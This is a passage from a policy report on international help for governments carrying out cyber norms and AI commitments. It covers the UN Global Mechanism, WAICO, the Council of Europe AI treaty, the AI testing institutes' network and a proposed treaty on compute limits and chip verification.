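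Makumane and Martynova describe a long disagreement about the portal's purpose. Brazil and India want a single UN site that matches needs with resources, because a small ministry cannot search dozens of platforms. Canada, Britain and the Netherlands have warned against duplicating what already exists. A speaker told the July plenary that one existing site, the Cybil portal, offers 74 documents and information on about 100 past projects on carrying out the norms. A UN survey found dozens of programmes and platforms, so part of the problem, as with resolution 1540, may be access to existing help.

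### Who should pay

Many developing countries want a UN voluntary fund to pay for training and for their delegates to attend meetings. The African Group, Brazil, Egypt and Iran pressed for it in the talks that ended in July 2025. The United States, the EU, Canada and France had doubts, citing the UN's shortage of money and the risk of duplicating existing schemes. Members owed the UN $760 million in dues at the end of 2024.

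Governments also disagreed about where the money should come from. The African Group wanted companies and foundations to contribute, since they could add far more than states alone. Russia and Nicaragua objected that companies, and the governments behind them, might use the money to influence recipients' policies.

Delegations also disagreed about whether access to the fund should depend on a state's progress on the norms. Some rejected any such link. Having no link would protect poor countries from political pressure, but it would also leave the fund without the leverage that the ozone treaty's committee had over Mauritania. The talks ended with an agreement to keep working on the idea. According to a United Nations transcript from July 2026, South Africa looked forward to more discussion of how to develop the fund. Malawi welcomed the fund's "establishment", although the fund had not yet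 been established.

For now, individual donors pay for much of the help. Seven Western governments have sponsored a fellowship that brings more women into the UN talks. Albania says the fellowship has helped its officials attend since 2022, but said it had "previously" received American support. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia and UNODA launched a training programme for delegates, according to the UN transcript. A government can withdraw this kind of support at any time, which is one of the main arguments for a common fund.

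### From a working group to a permanent forum

Governments discussed the fund and the portal in a working group open to all UN members, which met from 2021 to 2025 under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor. Gafoor deliberately moved slowly, so that governments could, for instance, agree to have a portal without deciding how much control the UN would have over the help listed there. This approach produced consensus in a bad period for diplomacy, but left some of the hardest questions to the group's successor.

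That successor is the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN forum on the subject since talks began in 1998. It works in five-year cycles, with annual meetings for four years and a review conference in the fifth, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. It takes decisions by consensus, so any state can block one. Because the forum is permanent, governments no longer have to negotiate its replacement, but they have also lost the deadline that used to force a compromise.

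The organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 showed how this could slow the work. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that governments could not agree on the agenda for July or on how to choose the leaders of two thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, proposed appointing one leader from a developed country and one from a developing country for each group. The EU, Egypt and many others supported this. Russia, Iran and China wanted members to approve the choices by consensus, and Russia added that equal shares would over-represent developed countries, which make up less than a fifth of the UN.

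López went ahead with the appointments. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the group on capacity-building. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that most delegations welcomed the appointments at the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, although Nicaragua and Venezuela questioned the procedure. The session also adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027.

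The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The threats group will start with new dangers to critical infrastructure. The other will discuss the basic capacities a state needs to protect that infrastructure and follow the norms. Both groups are informal and cannot take binding decisions. Brazil warned in March that they could produce discussion but no action unless members agreed how the full meeting would consider their recommendations. It suggested adding a short formal segment for decisions to each group's meeting.

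### Half the applicants blocked

Companies run much of the internet, and private researchers investigate many attacks, but they can attend the full sessions only if no government objects. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026. The rules published by UNODA do not require an objecting state to give a reason. The chair can consult for up to three months to try to resolve an objection, but López did so without success.

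Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), made on behalf of more than 30 organisations and experts, protested against governments' use of objections to block organisations from taking part. Governments that defend the objections say that every member agreed to the rules allowing them and that these rules help keep politics out of the discussion. Several of the blocked organisations have direct experience of the subject. Some governments used the work of excluded groups anyway. Italy, which said that Russia had blocked four Italian organisations, included some of their contributions in its own statements. Germany recommended a study of confidence-building measures by Interface, a group that could not attend.

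Members have not settled whether the same restrictions apply to the thematic groups. Canada reads the 2025 agreement as allowing outside experts to take part throughout, while Iran says the rules for the full sessions also apply to the groups. The question matters most for the group on threats, because people who repair attacked networks often know more about threats than diplomats do.

### Norms or a treaty

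Russia wants legally binding agreements. NAIIS, a Russian association of experts in the field, reports that the Russian delegation stressed the need for them in July, along with improvements to the contact directory and a new plan for UN-run cyber exercises for developing countries. The association would like new obligations to draw on a UN convention on "international information security" that Russia has promoted. Many Western governments distrust that term because Russia uses it to cover controlling information as well as computer security.

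Other states support binding rules. Algeria argued in July that governments need legal certainty because attacks are fast and hard to attribute. It also argued that states able to agree on eleven voluntary norms could agree on binding ones. Nicaragua cited the UN cybercrime treaty as proof that such negotiations can succeed. Cuba said that confidence-building measures alone cannot guarantee the peaceful use of technology.

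The United States said that existing international law is sufficient and that it would oppose any wording suggesting a need for new obligations. It called reopening the legal debate a "stalking horse for treaty-making". The EU, Switzerland and many smaller states also want to focus on carrying out what governments have already agreed. Switzerland counted more than 36 countries that had published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. China says that developing the rules further is as important as carrying them out.

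A treaty would make breaches more serious in law but no easier to prove. The American preference for relying on existing law also has a weakness, because governments that all accept that law still disagree about what it forbids. The consensus rule favours states that do not want a treaty, because any one state can block negotiations.

### Why verification is hard

A cyber weapon is usually a piece of code that exploits a flaw in someone else's software. It fits on a laptop and its owner can copy it, so destroying one copy in front of an inspector doesn't prove that no others remain. Showing the code to the inspector could also make it useless, because the software's maker could learn of the flaw and fix it. During the 2021–2025 talks, a few states proposed more openness about cyber capabilities, but Dominioni reports that the idea won no further support. Inspectors would therefore have no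 declarations to check.

Defenders who find an intruder may still not know what the intruder wanted. A spy who enters a power company's network to read its files could later use the same access to cut off the electricity. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had entered US infrastructure to prepare for possible sabotage in a crisis. China denied involvement. The norm on critical infrastructure forbids damaging it, which the hackers had not yet done.

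*Attribution*, or finding out who was responsible, is also difficult. Investigators trace servers and compare code with code from earlier attacks, but attackers rent machines in other countries and plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics made their code look North Korean, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. A government's best evidence may come from intercepted messages or its own access to the attackers' computers. It would lose the source if it published that evidence, so other countries often have to take the accusation on trust.

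Many of the governments that would have to accept inspections use offensive cyber tools themselves. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a software flaw with code stolen from the US National Security Agency. A government that stockpiles such code has reason to fear that any inspection of its rivals would lead to an inspection of its own agencies.

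### Checking conduct and naming attackers

An alternative is to check governments' actions rather than their tools. In the hospital example, outsiders could see whether the other government answered the notification and whether the server went offline. A record of such cases would show more than a completed checklist, but governments could find new ways to cheat. A government could answer politely while its hackers moved to another server, or send a rival hundreds of weak complaints to make it look unresponsive.

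Others have proposed an independent body to investigate major attacks and say who was behind them. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an organisation modelled partly on the IAEA, with experts from governments, companies and universities. *Stateless Attribution*, a report that the RAND Corporation wrote for Microsoft that year, recommended a consortium of technical experts and academics that would exclude governments. It would investigate attacks and publish its evidence so that others could test its conclusions.

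Such a body would help states that cannot investigate alone. Tonga and its partners Australia and New Zealand jointly and publicly said who was responsible for a 2025 attack on Tonga's health system, but not every small state has such partners. Companies can supply much of the evidence. Microsoft helped investigate a 2022 attack on Albania's government systems before Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran over it, and Microsoft also blamed Iran. Iran denied the charge, and would probably have denied it regardless of who made it.

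The RAND design would make the body more independent but deprive it of secret intelligence, which is sometimes the only proof. The body would also have no power to demand records from a victim or a hosting company. If most of its experts came from American firms, Russia and China could easily dismiss its findings. Powerful states may also prefer to decide for themselves when to accuse someone. Britain reminded the July plenary that the contact directory does not affect a state's right to attribute an attack publicly.

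Governments have not created a body to attribute cyberattacks. Even the chemical weapons secretariat, which has inspectors, has a standing task of attributing attacks only for Syria. Governments might more easily accept a cyber body that, at a victim's request, established how an attack worked and which machines it came from, then left them to decide whom to blame. Côte d'Ivoire asked for something close to this in July, when it urged states to establish the facts rigorously and avoid premature accusations.

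## AI organisations and treaties that already exist

Governments have fewer sources of help with AI commitments than with completing a chemical weapons law. The Council of Europe has written a binding treaty on AI, and China has founded an AI organisation in Shanghai, but neither had enough ratifications at the last count in 2026. The UN has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, but neither places duties on states. A network of government testing institutes does the most technical work, mainly among countries that already have experts.

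### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harms such as biased welfare systems and manipulated elections. It has no compute threshold or special rules for frontier AI.

A state that joins must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and must have somewhere to complain. The state must have a way to assess and reduce risks, and must consider whether to ban some uses. It must also name at least one oversight body with the independence, powers, expertise and money to do the job.

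The duties are looser for companies acting on their own behalf. A state must address the risks they create, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, so a government could comply fully while its army trained a dangerous model. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and most research is exempt until someone tests a system in a way that could affect people's rights.

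The EU ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, by the Council of Europe's count. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. That had not happened by June, when *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl, still listed Canada, Georgia, Iceland and Japan, among others, as having signed but not ratified. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three member states. EU countries have so far left membership to the EU, which already has its own AI Act. The three will therefore probably have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU.

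Once the treaty is in force, its members will meet in a Conference of the Parties, staffed by the Council of Europe's secretariat. The conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty, help settle disputes and hold public hearings. Members from outside the Council of Europe will have to contribute to the conference's costs. Each member must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and companies. The conference will have no inspectors, so it will depend on governments' own reports, as the 1540 Committee does.

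The treaty encourages members to help other states follow its terms and join, but it creates no fund or training office for this. The Council of Europe could add one later, as it did for the Budapest Convention 13 years after that treaty opened for signature.

### Assessing one AI system, step by step

The most practical help the Council of Europe offers is HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. Governments can use another method if it meets the requirements of the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

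Suppose a welfare ministry wants an AI system to pick out benefit claims for fraud investigators. Under HUDERIA it would work through four tasks:

1. **Analyse the context.** The ministry writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, who built it and how caseworkers will use it. It lists the rights at stake, here privacy, equal treatment and access to benefits, and decides whether the risks justify a full assessment. A tool that corrects spelling in letters would probably go no further.
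2. **Involve the people affected.** The ministry works out who could be harmed and asks them about it. For this system that means claimants, welfare charities and caseworkers, and the consultation can continue through the later tasks.
3. **Assess the risks.** For each possible harm, the ministry judges how grave it would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is.
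4. **Plan the response.** The ministry first tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce what it cannot avoid, and finally to restore or compensate people. It might remove nationality from the data, require a caseworker to review every flagged claim, and set up a quick appeal.

The ministry repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes. In a similar real case, the Dutch tax authority used nationality as a risk factor when screening childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A careful assessment might well have revealed the problem at the start.

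The ministry that wants an AI system would usually carry out the HUDERIA assessment itself, and it could rate an awkward risk as unlikely. A strong oversight body is needed to review the results, but the treaty provides no money for that kind of institution-building. HUDERIA is also a poor fit for frontier AI. It starts from a particular use in a particular setting, whereas a regulator of frontier models has to find out what a model can do before anyone knows who will use it.

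### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

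The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. According to Magliveras (2026), WAICO will deal only with civilian AI, and its functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- increase cooperation on capacity-building
- coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source software
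- promote global AI governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

WAICO's listed functions are mostly matchmaking and capacity-building, and none involves checking what members do. A country that joins owes a yearly contribution, but these functions don't let WAICO make it license a developer or pass a law. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty. Its members would have to want binding rules, though, and China has based the organisation's appeal on each state's right to choose its own path.

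A Council of all the members will take decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the leadership was still unsettled in August 2026. The Council will try to decide by consensus, but failing that, it can act by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, which would be 26 if there were 38 members, and 18 votes could carry a decision if all 26 voted. This rule would prevent one government from blocking everything, which is possible in the biological weapons talks.

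The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). WAICO could therefore start work with only China and two other members. Magliveras warns that one vote might then be enough to pass a decision. The quorum would be two, but if only two members attended, both would have to vote in favour unless one abstained. The larger problem is that WAICO would have so few members besides China, whatever its voting rules.

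### Who will pay for WAICO, and what it will teach

WAICO's members will pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council can take account of a country's wealth. It can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Compulsory contributions would give WAICO a steadier income than the donations that fund workshops on biological weapons.

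WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services. This creates a conflict of interest, because an adviser should sometimes tell a ministry not to buy an AI system, and an organisation that earns money from the project has a reason not to give that advice. The nuclear agency faces a similar complaint, but it at least keeps its inspectors in a separate department.

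China itself has made the clearest offer so far. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, nearly three times as many people as the nuclear agency trained in safeguards in the year to June 2025. How much this helps with regulation depends on who gets the places, because a country can train hundreds of engineers to build farming apps and still have nobody who can examine a developer's safety tests.

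SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European organisations, also asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited technology of their own, so they will depend on whoever supplies it. An official who learns to test AI with Chinese tools is likely to write rules that fit those tools. The training would still be useful to a country with no tests, but its rules might then be hard to reconcile with European ones.

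### Who joined and who stayed out

WAICO had grown to 38 members by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam had sent representatives to a signing on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). SESEC's list of 37 members, published that month, has 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The list includes China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya.

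No G7 or EU country was on the list, nor were India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it already has binding rules. American allies have a more direct reason. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. It was preparing a letter telling partners that they would lose their place in its coalition if they also joined China's, according to a Reuters story, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The draft went further than the signed texts, under which Pax Silica is not binding and WAICO is open to every state. It did not name China or WAICO, and the State Department had not sent it by mid-August, Stanciuc reports.

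Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. Georgia has similarly signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty. Small states have good reason to join more than one arrangement, because they need training, chips and computing power from anyone who will provide them. A rule forcing them to choose would cut off one source of help before either has delivered much.

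### The UN's panel, its dialogue and a fund on paper

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals for three years. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

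The panel's job is to produce a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments what to do. It published its first report in June 2026, in time for the dialogue's first session in Geneva in July. At the dialogue, governments, companies and other groups exchange views, and the chairs write a summary. The next session is due in New York in 2027. UN staff support both bodies, using existing resources and donations.

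States have no duties under either arrangement, and Magliveras notes that the UN is not discussing an AI treaty. A panel report can still help a small ministry, because few governments can afford a team to read the research on AI risks. An official arguing for a new law can also cite a report from a panel the General Assembly appointed. But the panel does not review bills, and it has no right to see a company's models or data, so it depends on what developers and researchers publish.

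The UN's proposed funding for AI is larger than any it has in place. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries acquire skills, data and computing power. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, about three times the ozone fund's budget for 2024–2026. But contributions would be voluntary, and the largest potential donor voted against the scientific panel that same month. Computing power could also absorb most of the money, leaving less for regulators.

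A ministry can already get advice on rules from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. All UNESCO members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and dozens of countries have since used the agency's readiness assessment. The assessment reviews a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, somewhat as a nuclear advisory mission does, and ends with recommendations. It covers AI policy in general, so its advice is more about data protection or education than about licensing frontier developers.

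### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain coordinates it. Members sign no treaty, and each government pays its own staff.

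The network's main product has been a series of joint tests meant to improve testing methods rather than rank models. American, British and Singaporean testers began in 2024 with Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. They measured its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the results.

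A larger group then tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers, but found that people still had to check its grades. In 2025 the network began testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It tested whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could hack. Testers had to read the record of each step an agent took, because the final answer alone could be misleading.

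The number of attempts an agent gets shows how much method matters. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a test system on each try, and each try is independent. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20 per cent. Another that allows ten attempts will record

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent, for the same agent on the same task. If an agreement banned the release of any agent with a success rate above 50 per cent, one government could honestly report that the agent was legal and another that it was not. The nuclear agency at least has agreed figures for measurement error, whereas AI testers are still working out which settings to hold constant.

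The network cannot demand access to a model. Some members get access, often before release, through voluntary agreements with companies. The EU's AI Office is an exception, because EU law lets it request documents from developers and evaluate their models. But it has these powers as the EU's regulator and cannot use them on behalf of a country outside the EU, such as Kenya.

### What Kenya can get

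Kenya joined the network without a testing institute of its own and is a founding member of WAICO, so it is better connected than most developing countries. Suppose its government decided to license large data centres and wanted help with the legislation, the inspectors and the tests.

| Arrangement | What it requires of states | Staff and money | Help for Kenya | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
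| Council of Europe treaty | Laws, an oversight body and reports, once in force | Council of Europe secretariat; members pay | HUDERIA, which anyone can use | Governments' own reports |
| WAICO | A yearly contribution, once in force | Secretariat in Shanghai; members and approved donors pay | Matchmaking and training, both still to start | Nothing |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | Independent experts and UN staff; UN resources and donations | Summaries of research | Nothing |
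| Institutes' network | Nothing | National institutes; each government pays its own | Test methods and a part in joint tests | Models its members can get access to |

Kenya could borrow ideas for its bill from the Council of Europe's treaty, but it could join only after the treaty takes effect and the Council invites it. None of the four has lawyers who regularly review AI bills clause by clause, as the chemical weapons secretariat's lawyers do for chemical weapons bills. Kenya could apply for some of China's training places for its inspectors. Nobody has offered Kenya the kind of multi-year support the nuclear agency gives through COMPASS, or a mentor like the Indian authority that advises Kenya's chemical weapons office.

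The network can help most with the tests. Its work in Kiswahili can reveal weaknesses that an English test would miss, and Kenyan officials can learn the methods by taking part. But the methods are of limited use without engineers and computing power, and the network has no fund for either. When the network was launched, the United States set aside $3.8 million for work on safe AI in partner countries through its aid agency, which it closed the following year.

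If a Kenyan data centre operator then gave false figures about its chips, no international body could send anyone to count them. The network comes closest to verification because its members can test what models do, but they do not inspect sites. The Council of Europe's conference could not settle the matter either, even with Kenya as a member, because it would rely on a report from the same government that had believed the operator.

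## Proposed treaty bodies for frontier AI

No international body can count the chips in a data centre or stop a company from training an AI model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would create one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group which warns that *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

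The draft gives decision-making power to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint a director-general to lead the Coalition Technical Body, which would serve as the technical secretariat.

### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller runs without approval. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum, and by the middle of that year 50 to 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ operations.

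Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is a substitute that needs regular adjustment, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, a run at the limit would produce a model that had once needed

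10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. In an emergency, the director-general can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

States would have to update their laws to match these changes, as they do for the chemical weapons schedules. A law could refer to "the current limit" instead of giving a number, but some parliaments might refuse to let an international official change what counts as a crime.

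### One training run, step by step

If Kenya joined the treaty, a university in Nairobi would need approval to train a Kiswahili language model with 5 × 10²² operations, even though that is well below the banned level.

1. The Kenyan government reports the plan to the Coalition Technical Body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations.
2. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Each side must agree in writing before training starts, and either can refuse or ask for changes.
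3. During training, the Coalition Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.
4. Afterwards it can test the finished model, partly to see whether the limits are still low enough.

The draft's unit of computing power is the H100, an Nvidia chip. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 1,000 of them, the Nairobi run would take

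5 × 10²² ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 50,500 seconds,

or about 14 hours. Getting inspectors from two countries to Nairobi would probably take longer than the training. The Coalition Technical Body can exempt types of work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it would probably need a long list of exemptions to prevent a queue.

The Kenyan government can only report a training run it knows about. Even this seemingly small role would require a law that makes the university disclose its plans and an official who can tell whether the estimate is plausible.

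### Registering the chips

The draft covers any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A training run on them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Each government must find every such cluster on its territory and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. It then sends the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before anyone moves chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are if they accept monitoring. Smaller clusters may have to move into shared buildings,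 where their owners would use them remotely.

National authorities would do most of the searching. They can require owners to report, collect sales records from manufacturers and distributors, ask electricity companies for records, visit sites, and interview the people who build data centres. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. Foreign governments can see sites of that size in satellite images and compare them with the register. They depend more on the national authority for smaller clusters, and can check its work by sampling the sales records and accompanying its officials.

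The draft's deadlines conflict. Article V gives governments 120 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster. Under an appendix, they would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A government that followed the appendix could be in breach of the treaty for about 20 months.

Even the longer period may be too short for countries that need new legislation. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for regulating private companies under a treaty. Congress passed that law in October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention took effect. The Marshall Islands had still not passed its own law after 21 years.

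Tracking new chips should be easier, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so the draft suggests copying the three-way agreement with the United States under which the nuclear agency inspects Taiwan's reactors. Members could normally sell chips only to one another, which would give any country that wants a data centre a reason to join.

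### What inspectors could verify, and when

Locating chips and determining what they are being used for are different tasks. Scher and colleagues suggest that some checks could start with existing equipment, while others need years of development.

| What inspectors want to know | How they would check | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Satellite images, electricity and sales records | Now |
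| Whether the declared chips are there | Site visits, serial numbers, cameras | Now |
| Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Measurements of power and network traffic, repeats of declared work | Now, with constant access to the site, though the methods are immature |
| The same, without inspectors on site | Secure monitoring features in the chips | After two to five years of development, plus time to install them |
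| What kind of work a running model is doing | Review of how people use it | Unclear |

The operator declares what a group of chips did, and inspectors rerun part of the job to see whether the results match. Inspectors can also make large-scale training impractical from the start by having slower cables connect the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so a chatbot could still answer questions over the slower cables. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

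The International Atomic Energy Agency already does some comparable work, using more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Harack, Trager and others were also optimistic about existing technology in their 2025 study. But current methods would require foreign inspectors to be inside commercial data centres almost permanently, which few owners would welcome. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

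Secure features in the chips would reduce the need for visits. A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that features able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year, so they did not shorten the estimate. Producing enough new chips with these features might take four more years. They hope existing chips can be adapted in one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are, so a good national register would also help bring secure features into use sooner.

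The last row of the table is the most worrying. Scher and colleagues thought they could concentrate on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption now looks doubtful. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing "automated AI development". If models can do the research themselves, inspectors also need to know what the models are working on.

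Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggest that the United States and China start by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This could begin sooner than a worldwide chip register and would involve far fewer national authorities. An auditor inside a company could also see what its models are used for, which a power meter cannot measure. But audits would provide less assurance about work outside those companies.

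### Restrictions on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. The Coalition Technical Body would divide this research into two classes, one banned and one allowed under monitoring. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

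Each government would have to assign a national agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish breaches. It would also need a secure way for scientists to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese staff would interview researchers and could place auditors in some organisations. The Coalition Technical Body might also monitor where people with relevant experience work.

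Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A small agency might be able to keep track of that many people, but not of the roughly 70,000 who attend the leading AI conferences or the million or so who work for companies that make AI hardware. The draft also gives governments a reason to keep files on scientists, which a repressive government could use for other purposes, much as it could misuse training in phone forensics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think uncontrolled AI development would concentrate power far more.

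### Who would do what

| Task | Each government | Coalition Technical Body | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Enforces the ban and reports runs that need approval | Reviews code and data, and can pause a run | Approve each reported run on site |
| Existing chips | Finds, registers and consolidates them | Coordinates inspections and approves transfers | Make their own checks, using intelligence |
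| New chips | Admits monitors to factories and controls sales | Tracks chips from factory to data centre | Must both approve sales of chip-making equipment |
| Use of chips | Gives inspectors constant access | Chooses the methods and develops better ones | Receive all the results |
| Research | Runs an agency and punishes breaches | Decides what is banned or monitored | Interview researchers and provide auditors |
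| Suspected breaches | Opens the site within 24 hours and protects whistleblowers | Receives reports and keeps lists of inspectors | Must both approve a special inspection |

The duties in the first column would require work from several ministries. Besides the bans, a government must have laws that void secrecy agreements when an employee reports a breach, and must offer asylum to whistleblowers from abroad. If another member accuses it of breaking the rules, it must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A country with one data centre and no AI specialists would struggle to meet these deadlines.

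None of the draft's articles provides help with these duties. Governments may ask for outside help finding chips, but the draft does not assign anyone to give it. The Coalition Technical Body would answer questions about which research is allowed, and its work on monitoring technology would presumably benefit everyone. Only members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget, but other countries would still have to pay for their own agencies and secure buildings, and for any compensation to chip owners.

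Scher and colleagues cite a useful precedent for assistance, the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in the 1990s and kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The draft could put thousands of AI researchers out of work but contains no similar programme.

Asking for help could also be dangerous, because the Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A government that told the body its register was incomplete would be telling both countries. The nuclear agency at least tries to keep its advisers apart from its inspectors. Penalties for a violation include more monitoring, the loss of AI hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks or military force to stop the development of superintelligence. A government that was merely disorganised might therefore keep quiet. Letting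 governments correct their first register without penalty for a period would make it safer for them to be honest.

### Two governments in charge

The two-member council could act quickly because it would not need long meetings of 190 countries. But it decides by consensus, so either government could block the budget or a special inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a special inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on each power to watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services. Other countries would not have that reassurance. The council can also amend the treaty alone, while the other members can only make recommendations.

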